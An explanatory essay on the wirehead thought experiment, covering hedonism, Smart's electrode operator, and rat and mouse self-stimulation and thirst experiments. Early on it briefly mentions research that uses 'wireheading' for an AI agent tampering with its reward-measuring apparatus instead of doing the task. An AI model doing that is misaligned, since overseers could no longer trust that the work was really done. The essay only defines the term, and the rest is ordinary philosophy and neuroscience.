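# The Wirehead Thought Experiment: What Would a Maximiser of Pleasure Do With a Pleasure Switch?

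## What is a wirehead, and what is the thought experiment meant to test?

A wirehead is a person, animal or machine that produces its own pleasure or reward signal directly, by working a switch, instead of through the things that normally cause it. The switch may be a lever that sends current through an electrode in the brain, an implant that responds to light, or an imaginary device that works perfectly. A wirehead could press a button to get the pleasure of a meal without eating. Philosophers use the case to ask whether an agent (anything that chooses among actions) wants pleasure itself or wants other things that happen to bring pleasure.

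In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain regions of their own brains. According to Reason (2017), their work inspired Larry Niven's Known Space stories, whose characters use brain implants to stimulate their pleasure centres. Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 novella "Death by Ecstasy".

Computer scientists have since borrowed the term. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" to mean tampering by an agent with the apparatus that measures its reward, instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. This is why the definition above mentions a reward signal, which is the number or nerve signal that trains or steers an agent, and not the events that normally cause it. A pupil who changes his mark in the teacher's book instead of learning the lesson does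 much the same thing.

A hedon is an imagined unit of pleasure. If a hot bath gives a tired person 5 hedons and a cup of tea gives 2, the bath is more pleasant, and the two together give 7 if pleasures simply add up. No instrument counts hedons, but the unit lets people argue about amounts of pleasure without first settling how to measure them.

A maximiser is an agent that chooses the option it expects to yield the most of some quantity. The term means little until we specify the quantity. For example, a shopper who always buys the cheapest tin of tomatoes maximises money saved but may do badly at maximising flavour.

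Hedonism can refer to two claims that are easily confused. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, a daughter who visits her father in hospital does so to feel good afterwards or to escape the guilt of staying at home. Hedonism about value is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, the visit is good so far as it brings pleasure or relieves pain, for the father, the daughter or anyone else, and her motive is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* labels a similar pair of claims "motivational" and "normative", and quotes Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, who endorsed both in 1789 when he placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". One can hold either claim without the other. For example, a person may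 think that people pursue status, revenge or grandchildren with no thought of pleasure, and still think that only pleasure is good in itself.

### The logic of the test

In ordinary life, pleasure and its causes come together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a person is after. Suppose a man spends Sunday in his garden and enjoys it. A psychological hedonist will say that he gardens for the enjoyment, but his behaviour also fits the explanation that he wants roses and enjoys himself because he is getting them.

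The switch is meant to show which of a man's goals are means to pleasure. We imagine giving him effortless, unlimited pleasure and see which goals he drops and which he still pursues. People reason this way about smaller things. Suppose a woman walks to work, and her colleagues wonder whether she likes the walk or is saving the fare. If somebody gives her a free bus pass and she starts taking the bus, she was walking to save money. If she keeps walking, money was not the reason, or not the only one.

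Suppose that an hour in the garden gives the man 5 hedons and an hour at the switch gives him 100. Each hour he gardens, he forgoes 95 hedons. If he is a maximiser of his own pleasure, he will garden only if it lets him make up that loss later, for example by selling roses to pay for the switch's electricity. If the switch is cheap enough to run, he no longer has this reason. If he still gardens, either he has miscalculated or something besides his own pleasure motivates him.

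The man's choice is weaker evidence about why he wanted a goal if he drops it than if he keeps it. He may want roses for their own sake and still give them up because he also wants pleasure and the switch offers so much of it, just as someone who loves her home town may leave it for ten times the salary. To rule this out, we would have to imagine a switch that takes up no time or attention, so that he gets his 100 hedons whether or not he gardens and doesn't have to choose between roses and pleasure. But a maximiser of pleasure would then have no preference about gardening and might continue from habit, so no single version of the offer gives clear evidence both when he keeps the goal and when he drops it.

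What an agent does with the switch is evidence about psychological hedonism. Testing hedonism about value requires judging whether life at the switch is good, which the agent's choice does not settle. If everybody refused the switch, psychological hedonism would be hard to defend, but a hedonist about value could reply that everybody was making a mistake.

### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took up the question about value in what seems to be the first philosophical version of the case. His "electrode operator" appears in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. The passage is probably older than the book. The review *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1974) describes Smart's half as a revised edition of *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (1961), and Smart's remark that Olds and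 Milner did their experiments "some years ago" fits 1961 better than 1973. But the footnote to the passage cites a 1962 book, so Smart must have revised at least the footnote.

The date affects who came first, because a rival thought experiment appeared in 1962. In *The Scientist Speculates*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) asked whether a hedonist who cares about others ought to breed billions of rats and give each a pleasure machine that switches off at mealtimes so that the rats don't starve. Good thought the scheme absurd. Smart read him as offering a reductio ad absurdum of hedonism, a proof that the view must be false because it leads to absurdity, but Smart's own conclusion was more guarded.

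Smart was an act-utilitarian, so he judged an action only by how good its consequences are. Utilitarians have disagreed about what makes consequences good. Bentham counted pleasure alone, so that pushpin (a children's game) is as good as poetry if the pleasure is equal. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures higher than others. G. E. Moore thought that some states of mind, such as acquiring knowledge, have value apart from being pleasant. Smart expresses the difference roughly in algebra, with *x* standing for the pleasantness of an experience and *y* and *z* for its other qualities. Value for Mill behaves like *x* × *y* × *z*, which is zero whenever pleasantness is zero. Value for Moore behaves more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, which can be nonzero even when pleasantness is zero. We can add that value for Bentham is simply *x*.

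In an invented example, an hour of poetry has a pleasantness of 5 and scores 2 on each of its other two qualities, so Mill's product is 20. An hour at the switch has a pleasantness of 100 but scores 0.1 on each of the other two, so Mill's product is 1. Bentham's scores are 5 for the poetry and 100 for the switch.

Smart argues that the disagreement between Bentham and Mill makes little practical difference, because the higher pleasures are also more "fecund", Bentham's word for pleasures that lead to further pleasures. Pushpin grows dull and whisky causes a headache the next morning, whereas poetry can be enjoyed for a lifetime and mathematics helps to cure diseases and feed people. So even a schoolmaster who valued only pleasure would rather see his boys reading poetry than hanging about the tuckshop.

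This agreement no longer holds once electrodes can produce pleasure directly. Drawing on the rat experiments, Smart imagines "the voluptuary of the future", a bald man with several electrodes protruding from his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Factories run automatically, nobody fears disease, and people work a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time at the switch. Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should culminate in this, and recoils. "Men were made for higher things, one can't help wanting to say", he writes, but he then concedes that men were not made for anything, since natural selection produced them.

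A hedonist might hope to justify recoiling from the switch on grounds of fecundity, because too much sensual pleasure spoils later pleasure. Smart doubts that this applies to electrodes, since the current would bypass the body's chemistry, causing no excess of hormones and perhaps no weakening effect. He does allow that people might enjoy the switch so much that they neglected everything else and the human race died out. He therefore imagines a man who does his full share of work in the office or factory, then comes home to a few hours of contented electrode use in the evening, without bad after-effects. This pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that it no longer matters whether it leads to others. Smart then supposes that medicine, agriculture and engineering have become good enough for most people to spend most of their time this way. He says the pure hedonist would have to agree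 that this was the millennium for which humanity has been striving.

The evening version is harder for a hedonist to answer. Neglected children, lost work and the end of the species are all bad on hedonist grounds, so when the story includes these harms, a hedonist can object to the electrodes along with everyone else. The evening version leaves them out, so any remaining objection must be to the pleasure itself, or to a life with so much of that kind of pleasure in it.

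Smart next asks whether the operator is happy. He has no doubt that the man is contented and enjoying himself. He suggests that we hesitate to call him "happy" because being contented in a state is different from being contented at the prospect of it. Someone who learned that from tomorrow he must be an electrode operator would be upset today, because today he wants other things, perhaps to write a book or get into a cricket team. He might be upset even if he knew that he would then be perfectly satisfied. A person can also be contented at the prospect of something he won't be contented doing. Smart recalls buying a ticket for a cable car up a precipitous mountain, knowing that half-way up he would wish he had not, and he would have been annoyed if anyone had refused to sell it to him.

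Smart concludes from this that the word "happy" is partly descriptive and partly evaluative. It describes a person's state of mind, so it would be absurd to apply it to someone in constant pain or permanent dissatisfaction. It also expresses approval, because the speaker must be contented at the prospect of the other person being in that state of mind, and of enjoying it himself if the chance arose. We withhold the word from the electrode operator because we do not welcome his condition, even if he has everything he wants. The instruction to maximise happiness therefore contains two value judgements, one about what people ought to do and another about which contented lives count as happy, so two utilitarians who agree on every fact may still recommend very different futures.

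This does not refute hedonism, and Smart does not claim that it does. He held that ultimate ethical principles express attitudes, so when Bentham's follower welcomes the electrode world and Mill's follower does not, he thinks no further fact could show that either is wrong. A reader who believes there are such facts will want to know whether to trust the person who dreads the electrodes beforehand or the operator who, afterwards, would not trade his life for any other. The distinction between state and prospect explains why we feel pulled both ways, but it does not settle which attitude to trust. Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine, from 1974, raises the same difficulty with a device that can simulate any experience.

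### What the test assumes

The examples of the voluptuary, the evening operator and the man with the roses all depend on a switch that works as the story requires. Cannon (2013), in *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?*, describes an ideal switch that gives intense pleasure which can go on indefinitely, without fullness, fatigue or decline, while a computer adjusts the stimulation to keep the pleasure at its maximum from moment to moment. Such descriptions rely on four assumptions, each of which can fail.

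The thought experiment requires the switch to give real pleasure. Smart inferred that it would from the behaviour of the rats, which learned to press the lever and kept pressing it, sometimes for hours. But this shows only that something kept the rats pressing, which may not have been pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge reviewed the records of a human patient, B-19, who had pressed his own button compulsively. According to Gizmodo, Berridge doubted that the button gave real pleasure, because the man never said that he felt great and a true pleasure button should hardly need pressing every twelve seconds or so. If the switch gives less pleasure than the pressing suggests, a person who gives up everything else for it has not shown that he wanted those other things for pleasure.

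The switch's effect must not wear out, and there is some laboratory support for this assumption. Food loses its appeal as an animal fills up, but according to *On the neural computation of utility*, the rewarding effect of brain stimulation does not fall with recent "consumption", and an animal need not be hungry or thirsty to work hard for it. This is evidence about satiety, though, and a thought experiment about a whole life requires the effect to last for decades. If it fades, an agent that keeps up its friendships may only be insuring itself against the day when the stimulation no longer gives it pleasure.

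The switch must have no side effects. Berridge also describes a woman who activated her electrodes compulsively and said that they made her feel good, but also guilty and anxious while the current was on. An agent that refused such a switch might still be a perfectly good hedonist. Readers can also fail to imagine a switch without side effects, even when the story stipulates one. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) first reports a reaction that joy from a wire is worth much less than joy from music or company, then considers whether people look down on drug pleasures only because drugs tend to damage lives. Smart gives an example that applies here, though he uses it to discuss a sadist who harms nobody. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, cheese would now disgust us, and we could easily mistake the disgust for a discovery about cheese.

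Finally, the agent must understand the offer. A rat doesn't; it finds a lever and keeps pressing it for the current, without comparing two lives. A person can hear both lives described and still imagine the wrong thing, such as an addict's squalor or the boredom that follows an hour of any ordinary pleasure. Someone who has never felt anything like the promised pleasure also has to guess its size, so if he says no, he may be turning down 100 hedons or only the 10 he imagined.

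## Do animals with the switch give up food and water?

In self-stimulation, an animal or person operates a device that stimulates their own brain. In the standard experiment, a rat has a thin wire in its brain, insulated except at the tip. Pressing a lever sends a short burst of current down the wire, and the rat gets nothing else for pressing. If the rat presses much more often than it would by accident, psychologists call the current rewarding, meaning only that the animal tends to repeat whatever produced the current.

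An experimenter can give an animal something close to the choice between the roses and the switch by putting a lever that delivers current at one end of a box and food or water at the other. Some rats have starved themselves at the lever, as in the popular story that an animal will press until it dies, but these rats were on an unusual feeding schedule and had the electrode in a particular part of the brain.

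### How self-stimulation began

James Olds had trained as an experimental psychologist and had almost no experience with the brain when he joined Donald Hebb's laboratory in Montreal, so a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds aimed his first electrode at the reticular formation, a brainstem network that helps control arousal, but the tip ended up well forward of it, in the forebrain. The miss was lucky because, according to Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Milner and another student had already tried stimulating the reticular formation, hoping it would act as a reward, and their rats had tended to avoid the places where they received the current.

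Olds put his rat on an open surface and gave it quarter-second bursts of current from a hand-held button. According to Richard Thompson's memoir of Olds for the National Academy of Sciences (1999), the rat kept returning to where it had last received one. When Olds changed the place, the rat went to the new one. He could soon steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. The rat died before he and Milner had finished testing it, and they could not recover its brain, so an X-ray was their only evidence of where the electrode had been.

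For the experiments in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner moved to a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal presses a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. The rat gives itself the current, so nobody has to judge whether it seems keen. Olds described the first animal they tested this way in his 1956 Scientific American article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, and HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces the passage. After two to five minutes of learning, the rat pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current half an hour later, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

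In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how often rats pressed a pedal without current, as a baseline for judging how much they pressed for reward. The pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box, so a rat looking out would step on it. With no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, they pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. When the electrode was in a place where current was punishing, they pressed two or three times in the whole experiment. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more.

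Olds also made a rough map of where the current had these effects. Out of 76 electrodes in the middle and front of the brain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the other 29 had no effect on motivation. The rate of pressing also varied with the electrode's position. The fastest rats, with electrodes in part of the midbrain called the tegmentum, reached 7,000 presses an hour, or nearly two a second. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate eating and drinking, often reached 5,000. Those with electrodes at the front of the hypothalamus pressed between 400 and 1,100 times an hour, and some with electrodes near the front of the brain pressed only about 200 times.

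These differences matter for the wirehead case because there is more than one place to put the wire, although people often speak of "the pleasure centre". We should not expect a rat that presses the switch 200 times an hour to give up the same things for it as a rat that presses 7,000 times.

### What a rat will do to reach the lever

A rat in a small box might press fast without pursuing anything, because the current could set off a twitch or compulsion that happens to land its foot on the pedal again. Olds tested this possibility with a maze that had a pedal at the far end. Eight rats ran for current and seven for food, all after 24 hours without eating. The rats that ran for current learned almost as fast as the others and by the end ran just as fast.

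The first run of each day is the most informative because the rat had received no current since the previous day that could be driving it on. The rats took over 100 seconds on this run on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. They got faster because they had learned where the pedal was and went there, not because of a twitch.

In another experiment, Olds let a rat stimulate itself three times at one lever, after which it had to cross an electrified grid to a second lever for three more. He raised the shock to the rat's feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured to reach food. Olds judged that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. Shizgal reports that later experimenters had rats gallop uphill and leap over hurdles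 to get to the lever.

Rats do not always seek the strongest current they can get. In an experiment by Stein and Ray, illustrated in Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two levers gave a rat the same burst, but one also made later bursts a little stronger and the other made them weaker. Two rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits, one for four hours and the other for six. One possible reason is that stronger current spreads further from the tip of the wire. Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus a stronger current could slow a rat's pressing for a while, apparently because it had reached neighbouring cells whose stimulation was unpleasant or at least punishing.

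### Does the animal ever have enough?

To find out whether current loses its appeal with use, as food does, Olds varied how long the rats had access to the lever. Rats that had it for an hour a day usually kept up the same rate throughout the hour and for as many days or months as he tested them. Longer sessions showed a difference between electrode sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One of them, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or for all 24.

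The rat with the septal electrode behaved as if it wanted about an hour of stimulation a day, and did other things once it had received that much. A person who used a switch this way would still have most of the day for other activities. So results from some brain areas support the assumption that the switch never loses its appeal, but results from others do not.

The figures for speed and endurance come from different animals. In the 1958 article, one rat pressed about 5,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, and another pressed through the night at a rate of more than 2,000 an hour. The textbook caption in Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* describes rats that pressed "for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times per hour", so a reader could easily imagine 120,000 presses in a day.

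Shizgal suggests that the hypothalamic rats don't tire of the current because nothing builds up in the body. When a rat drinks sugar water, its stomach fills, and this makes the next sip less rewarding. Stimulation leaves nothing in the stomach, and it also bypasses the tongue and nose, through which a full stomach may affect the appeal of food. In one experiment he cites, nutrients in the gut did reduce the rewarding effect of stimulation, but less than they reduced that of sugar.

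### The starving rats

Olds had already tested a hungry rat with both food and brain stimulation by 1956. He withheld food for 24 hours, then put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, the rat received stimulation. It learned to go there and always stopped at that point, never reaching the mash. But a rat that has missed one day's food is not close to death, so we can't infer from this what it would have done on the third day or the sixth.

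The experiment behind the story of the starving rat came nine years later. In Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, rats could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation for one hour a day, which was their only chance to eat. Ten of the rats had electrodes aimed at the hypothalamus and the medial forebrain bundle, nerve fibres that run through it between the midbrain and the front of the brain. Six of them spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, more or less ignored the food, and starved. The other four kept their weight, and so did all four rats with electrodes in the septal area.

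Some of the rats gave up food they badly needed, day after day, for brain stimulation. This is evidence that the switch can outweigh a vital need. But eight of the fourteen rats faced the same choice and ate enough. The electrodes of the starving rats lay largely within the medial forebrain bundle, while those of the four surviving rats with hypothalamic electrodes lay further to the side.

The timetable also matters. Suppose a prison canteen opens for one hour a day, and prisoners can telephone their families only during that hour. A prisoner who talks for the whole hour misses his meal, and if he does this every day he will become ill. We could conclude that he cares a great deal about the calls, but not that he would talk until he starved if both were available all day, since he might then talk for ten hours and still eat three times. The rats in the 1965 experiment were in a similar position,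 except that a rat presumably cannot foresee during that hour how hungry it will be for the other twenty-three.

Other evidence suggests that short feeding periods are dangerous for rats even without electrodes. In experiments of the 1950s and early 1960s that restricted rats' food and measured how much they ran in a wheel, a surprisingly large proportion died. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, note that the starvation experiments used complicated feeding schedules, and that later researchers obtained much the same results with other novel or stressful signals in place of brain stimulation. If a running wheel can have the same effect, the starving rats are weaker evidence that the electrode has a unique power. The results may equally reflect how badly rats cope when they have only one hour a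 day to eat and something absorbing to do in that hour.

Hunger itself may also have made rats more likely to neglect food, because at some electrode sites it makes the current more attractive. Olds tested rats hungry and full on alternate days. One rat pressed 200 per cent more often when hungry at a current of 10 microamperes, although the difference disappeared at other strengths. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that every animal that would eat when the experimenters turned on the current also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that going without food often increased the rate considerably. So a rat with its electrode in one of these places could want both the food and the current more as it got hungrier, and its hunger would not reliably send it back to the food.

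### A lever that is always there

In the popular story, the animal has unlimited access to the lever, a condition the one-hour experiments do not test. Valenstein and Beer (1964) came closer in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*. They let one rat stimulate itself at any time for 20 days, and it averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 42,000 a day. The rat showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

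The average of 29 presses a minute includes any time the rat spent asleep, so it must have pressed faster than that when it was at the lever. No rat can live for 20 days without water, so this one must also have drunk, and it very probably ate and slept as well. It survived even though it never lost interest in the current. This was only one rat, though, and a stronger current or an electrode a millimetre away might have changed the result.

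Researchers can also separate the effects of the current from the effects of spending all day at a lever by giving animals the current without a lever. Furlanetti and colleagues did this because doctors had begun to treat severe depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, and the old reports of starving rats made people worry that this was unsafe. They implanted electrodes in the bundle on both sides of the brain in 16 rats and gave 12 of them continuous current for between three and six weeks. The rats did not control the current, and they always had food and water available.

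The stimulated rats lost between 4 and 6 per cent of their weight and then regained it while the current was still on. The youngest group took 25 days to get back to its starting weight and the oldest took 16. For up to 20 days the rats ate about a quarter less than before, perhaps because they were busy exploring. They moved around their cages much more on the first day of stimulation and somewhat more on the second. They drank as much water as before.

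This experiment resembles the imaginary switch that takes up no time or attention. The rats did not waste away, as they should have if current in the medial forebrain bundle removed an animal's interest in food and water. The rats of 1965 may therefore have starved because pressing took up the time they needed for eating. The comparison is not exact, because a steady current may affect the brain differently from short bursts that follow the animal's own actions, and the researchers set its strength a little below the level that caused side effects such as turning in circles. We also do not know whether these rats would have pressed a lever to get the current.

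### Thirst against the current

Thirst is a harsher test than hunger because a rat can go much longer without food than without water. Morgan and Mogenson (1966), in *Preference of water-deprived rats for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus*, offered thirsty rats a choice between water and current. The rats mostly pressed for current, but switched mostly to water when the experimenters turned the current down.

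Mogenson (1969), in *Effects of drugs on the preference between electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus and water*, gave rats the same choice and tried to change their preference with drugs. He started with 20 rats and kept the eight that drank when he stimulated them, which suggested that their electrodes were in a part of the hypothalamus involved in drinking. Each day the rats went 23 hours without water and then spent 15 minutes in a chamber with two levers, 15 centimetres apart. One lever gave a fraction of a second of current, and the other gave a twentieth of a millilitre of water.

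At a current of 20 to 30 microamperes, the rats ignored the water lever completely. At 12 to 20 microamperes they pressed it often, sometimes at least as often as the lever for current. Mogenson then tested drugs at these lower currents. After a control injection of salt water, one rat pressed 412 times for current and 460 times for water. After phenobarbital, a sedative that makes rats drink more, it pressed 130 times for current and 790 times for water. Amphetamine, which makes rats drink less and press more for stimulation, had the opposite effect. On amphetamine, none of the four rats that received the shortest bursts averaged more than two presses for water per session.

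Flavour could also change the rats' choice. Mogenson reports that when he and his colleagues sweetened the water with sugar or saccharin, rats that had gone nearly a day without drinking pressed for the drink instead of the current, even though they had preferred current of the same strength to plain water. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the switch overrides everything else. The current seems to compete with other rewards on something like a common scale, where a weaker current or a better drink can reverse the result.

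These thirsty rats also risked less than the starving ones. After each 15-minute test, they went back to their cages and had water for 45 minutes. A rat that spent the whole test pressing for current had to wait only a few minutes for a drink, and after several days of this routine it may have come to expect one. Its choice shows that it preferred current to water for 15 minutes, but not that it would have given up water altogether.

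The time since the last burst of current also affects the choice. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes an experiment in which thirsty rats received some free stimulation and then chose between two arms of a maze, one leading to water and the other to more stimulation. They went for the stimulation if they chose straight away or after a short delay, but for the water if they chose after a long delay. Free stimulation increases an animal's later pursuit of stimulation, which the paper calls the "priming effect".

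An animal at a lever is nearly always in the short-delay condition, because each press comes a second or so after the last. A thirsty rat might therefore stay at the lever without preferring a life of stimulation to a life with water, because it never goes long enough without stimulation for thirst to change its behaviour. Priming cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the rats in Olds's maze ran faster and faster to the pedal on the first run of the day, many hours after their last stimulation. Those rats were not offered water as an alternative, so the result does not show which they would have chosen.

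### Mice and light

An electrode stimulates whatever cells and passing fibres lie near its tip. Newer experiments use optogenetics to target particular nerve cells. Researchers insert a gene that makes these cells respond to light, then switch them on with a laser through an optical fibre in the brain. They most often choose cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in movement, learning and motivation.

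Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, gave eight mice a gene that made their dopamine cells sensitive to light, and gave four others a version without the light-sensitive part. None of the mice was short of food or water. The mice had two levers. Pressing either lever withdrew both for five seconds, but only one turned on the laser during that time. The eight mice with light-sensitive cells soon learned to press the laser lever, and the other four did not. When the researchers switched the laser to the other lever, the three mice they tested changed levers.

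To test whether the mice would tire of the stimulation, the researchers gave them two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first, whereas an animal pressing for food slows down as it fills up. When each burst took three presses, and later five, the mice pressed more and got about the same number of bursts. But when the number of presses required rose by five after every burst, they soon slowed down. When pressing no longer turned on the laser, they stopped much more quickly than animals usually stop working for food that no longer comes.

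These results, obtained with a much more precise tool, agree with those from the hypothalamic rats on satiety, although they cover only two hours, compared with Olds's 26. They do not show that a mouse would choose the laser over something it needed, because the mice had nothing to choose between. The mice gave up when the effort required rose steeply, which suggests that there were limits to what they would do for the laser.

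In a study of a molecule that suppresses appetite, *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, Dore, Krotenko and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between two bottles. One held a weak sugar solution. The other held sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, and came with laser stimulation of the mouse's dopamine cells. Each test lasted 20 minutes, and the mice had either eaten freely beforehand or gone six to eight hours without food.

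Going without food made the mice value the sugar more relative to the sweetener and the laser, and the appetite-suppressing molecule abolished this increase. Hunger therefore drew these mice towards the calories, as we would expect if the laser were one good thing among others and its relative worth depended on what the mouse lacked. Missing a few hours' food does a mouse little harm, and the cells were not the ones that Rossi and colleagues had stimulated. Still, the result counts against any general claim that an animal with a switch becomes indifferent to its needs.

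No controlled study appears to show a mouse dying of thirst at the lever. A test would have to give the animal constant access to both the lever and water, with a current strong enough to hold its attention. The closest is Valenstein and Beer's experiment, in which a rat had access to its lever for 20 days and was still alive and pressing when they stopped.

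## Does a thirsty mouse drink for pleasure?

When a thirsty rat ignores water and presses for current, we can conclude that the current is more pleasant than drinking only if we assume that rats drink for pleasure. They might instead drink to end an unpleasant state, as a walker takes a stone out of his shoe without expecting to enjoy it. Or thirst could drive them to water without pleasure or discomfort playing any part.

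These accounts predict different behaviour from a mouse with a pleasure switch. Suppose the switch gives 10 hedons a minute and drinking gives 3. A mouse that drinks only for pleasure will stay at the switch until drinking gives more than 10. Water becomes more pleasant as thirst increases, but perhaps not enough to keep the mouse from dying of thirst.

Now suppose that thirst is unpleasant and that drinking ends the discomfort at once. If the discomfort subtracts 4 hedons a minute, a minute at the switch still yields a net 6, and a mouse that looks only one minute ahead will stay there. If the discomfort rises to 12, the net falls to −2, so the mouse will go and drink. With these numbers, it leaves once the discomfort exceeds 7 hedons a minute, and after drinking it can return to the switch without the discomfort.

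If thirst is a pull without feeling, we cannot predict the mouse's behaviour by adding up pleasure and discomfort. The mouse goes wherever the pull is stronger, and it may leave the switch for water even though drinking will bring it no pleasure and relieve no discomfort.

Both accounts can explain whether a mouse chooses a lever or a water spout if we pick suitable strengths, so we can't tell which account is right by watching the mouse choose. Experimenters have learned more by switching on thirst in mice that don't need water, and by removing dopamine from animals that do need water.

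### Switching on thirst with light

A mouse detects a shortage of water with three small, connected areas at the front of its brain. Two of them, the subfornical organ and the OVLT, lie outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so their cells can monitor the blood directly. Both areas send signals to the third, the median preoptic nucleus. Researchers can make the thirst cells in any of these areas respond to light, then use light to make a mouse that has drunk its fill start drinking again.

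Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided having their hunger cells activated, and that activating thirst cells in the subfornical organ was also aversive. But avoidance alone does not show that mice drink for relief. If they do, a fall in thirst-cell activity should itself be rewarding, and a mouse should learn to do something just to cause it.

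William Allen and colleagues tested this in 2017. They kept mice without water for 48 hours, labelled the cells in the median preoptic nucleus that became active, and made those cells sensitive to light. Later, when the mice had plenty of water, flashes of light made them drink, and faster flashes made them drink more. The light also made them press a lever for water. When being on one side of a box turned on the light, the mice avoided that side.

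The researchers then left the light flashing and gave the mice a lever that stopped it for 20 seconds. The mice got no water for pressing, but they learned to press vigorously and kept pressing throughout a half-hour session. They pressed more when the flashes were faster. Control mice, whose cells had been labelled when they were not thirsty, did not learn to press. According to Medical Xpress' *Research uncovers the neurons that drive thirst* (2017), Allen took the results to suggest that animals drink to "feel less bad".

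*The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results in all three areas. Each press of one lever paused the light, while a second lever did nothing. Mice with light-sensitive cells in the median preoptic nucleus pressed the working lever 850 times on average, compared with 169 times for the subfornical organ and 134 for the OVLT. We might expect the larger number if signals from the other two areas combine in the median preoptic nucleus.

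An artificial signal could be unpleasant even if ordinary thirst is not, so it matters what these cells do when a mouse is naturally thirsty. Allen and colleagues found that the cells' activity fell within about a minute when thirsty mice drank freely, but not when they licked an empty bottle. When the mice had to press a lever for each small amount of water, the activity fell much more slowly and they kept licking for longer. This is how an animal would behave if it drank until an unpleasant signal stopped.

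Allen and colleagues also silenced the cells in mice that had gone without water, and the mice drank less even though they still needed water. A supporter of the relief account can say that they drank less because they had less discomfort to end. But the cells might also produce a pull towards water, which silencing them would weaken too.

### Drinking without discomfort

Leib and colleagues may have produced the urge to drink without the discomfort of thirst. They used light to stimulate fibres running from the median preoptic nucleus to three other parts of the brain, and in each case the mice drank eagerly. The mice avoided the light when it stimulated fibres to two parts of the hypothalamus, but not when it stimulated fibres to the paraventricular thalamus, a relay area near the middle of the brain.

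The mice stimulated in the thalamus seem to have drunk without any discomfort to relieve, but only five of them took the avoidance test, so it could have missed a weak effect. Mice would not press a lever to stop the light in any of the three brain areas, even the two where they avoided it. Leib and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant signal is divided among several pathways, which would make it hard to detect in any one of them. Even if the light caused no discomfort, it may have made water more pleasant, so the result does not establish that the mice were motivated to drink without any feeling.

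In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate hunger or thirst cells in mice before giving them anything to eat or drink. After an hour's stimulation of their hunger cells, well-fed mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight, even though the light was now off. Waiting half an hour before offering the food reduced the effect only slightly. The four mice whose thirst cells were stimulated, in the subfornical organ, drank heavily while the light was on, with about 508 licks compared with 3 in controls, but an hour's stimulation that ended before the water arrived did not make them drink more.

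So hunger cells seem to leave food more attractive for some time after they stop firing, while thirst cells in the subfornical organ affect drinking only while they are active. The relief account explains the thirst result easily, because once the signal stops there is nothing left to relieve. But the result would fit equally well if the signal made water more attractive only while it lasted.

The comparison with hunger also gives a reason for caution, because the findings on hunger conflict. Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided having their hunger cells activated, but Chen and colleagues found that mice would work to turn on the same kind of cell. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, thinks that something similar may happen with thirst. The stimulation in these experiments may have been unnaturally strong, and gentler stimulation might make mice drink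 without being unpleasant. He recalls that in the 1960s psychologists found that rats would work to turn on many of the electrodes that made them eat or drink. The psychologists had expected all such electrodes to be punishing, because they thought of hunger and thirst as unpleasant drives.

Allen's results answer part of this objection. With slower flashes, the mice drank less and also pressed less for a pause, so both drinking and unpleasantness increased with the flash rate over the range tested. Some other pattern of stimulation might still change one without the other.

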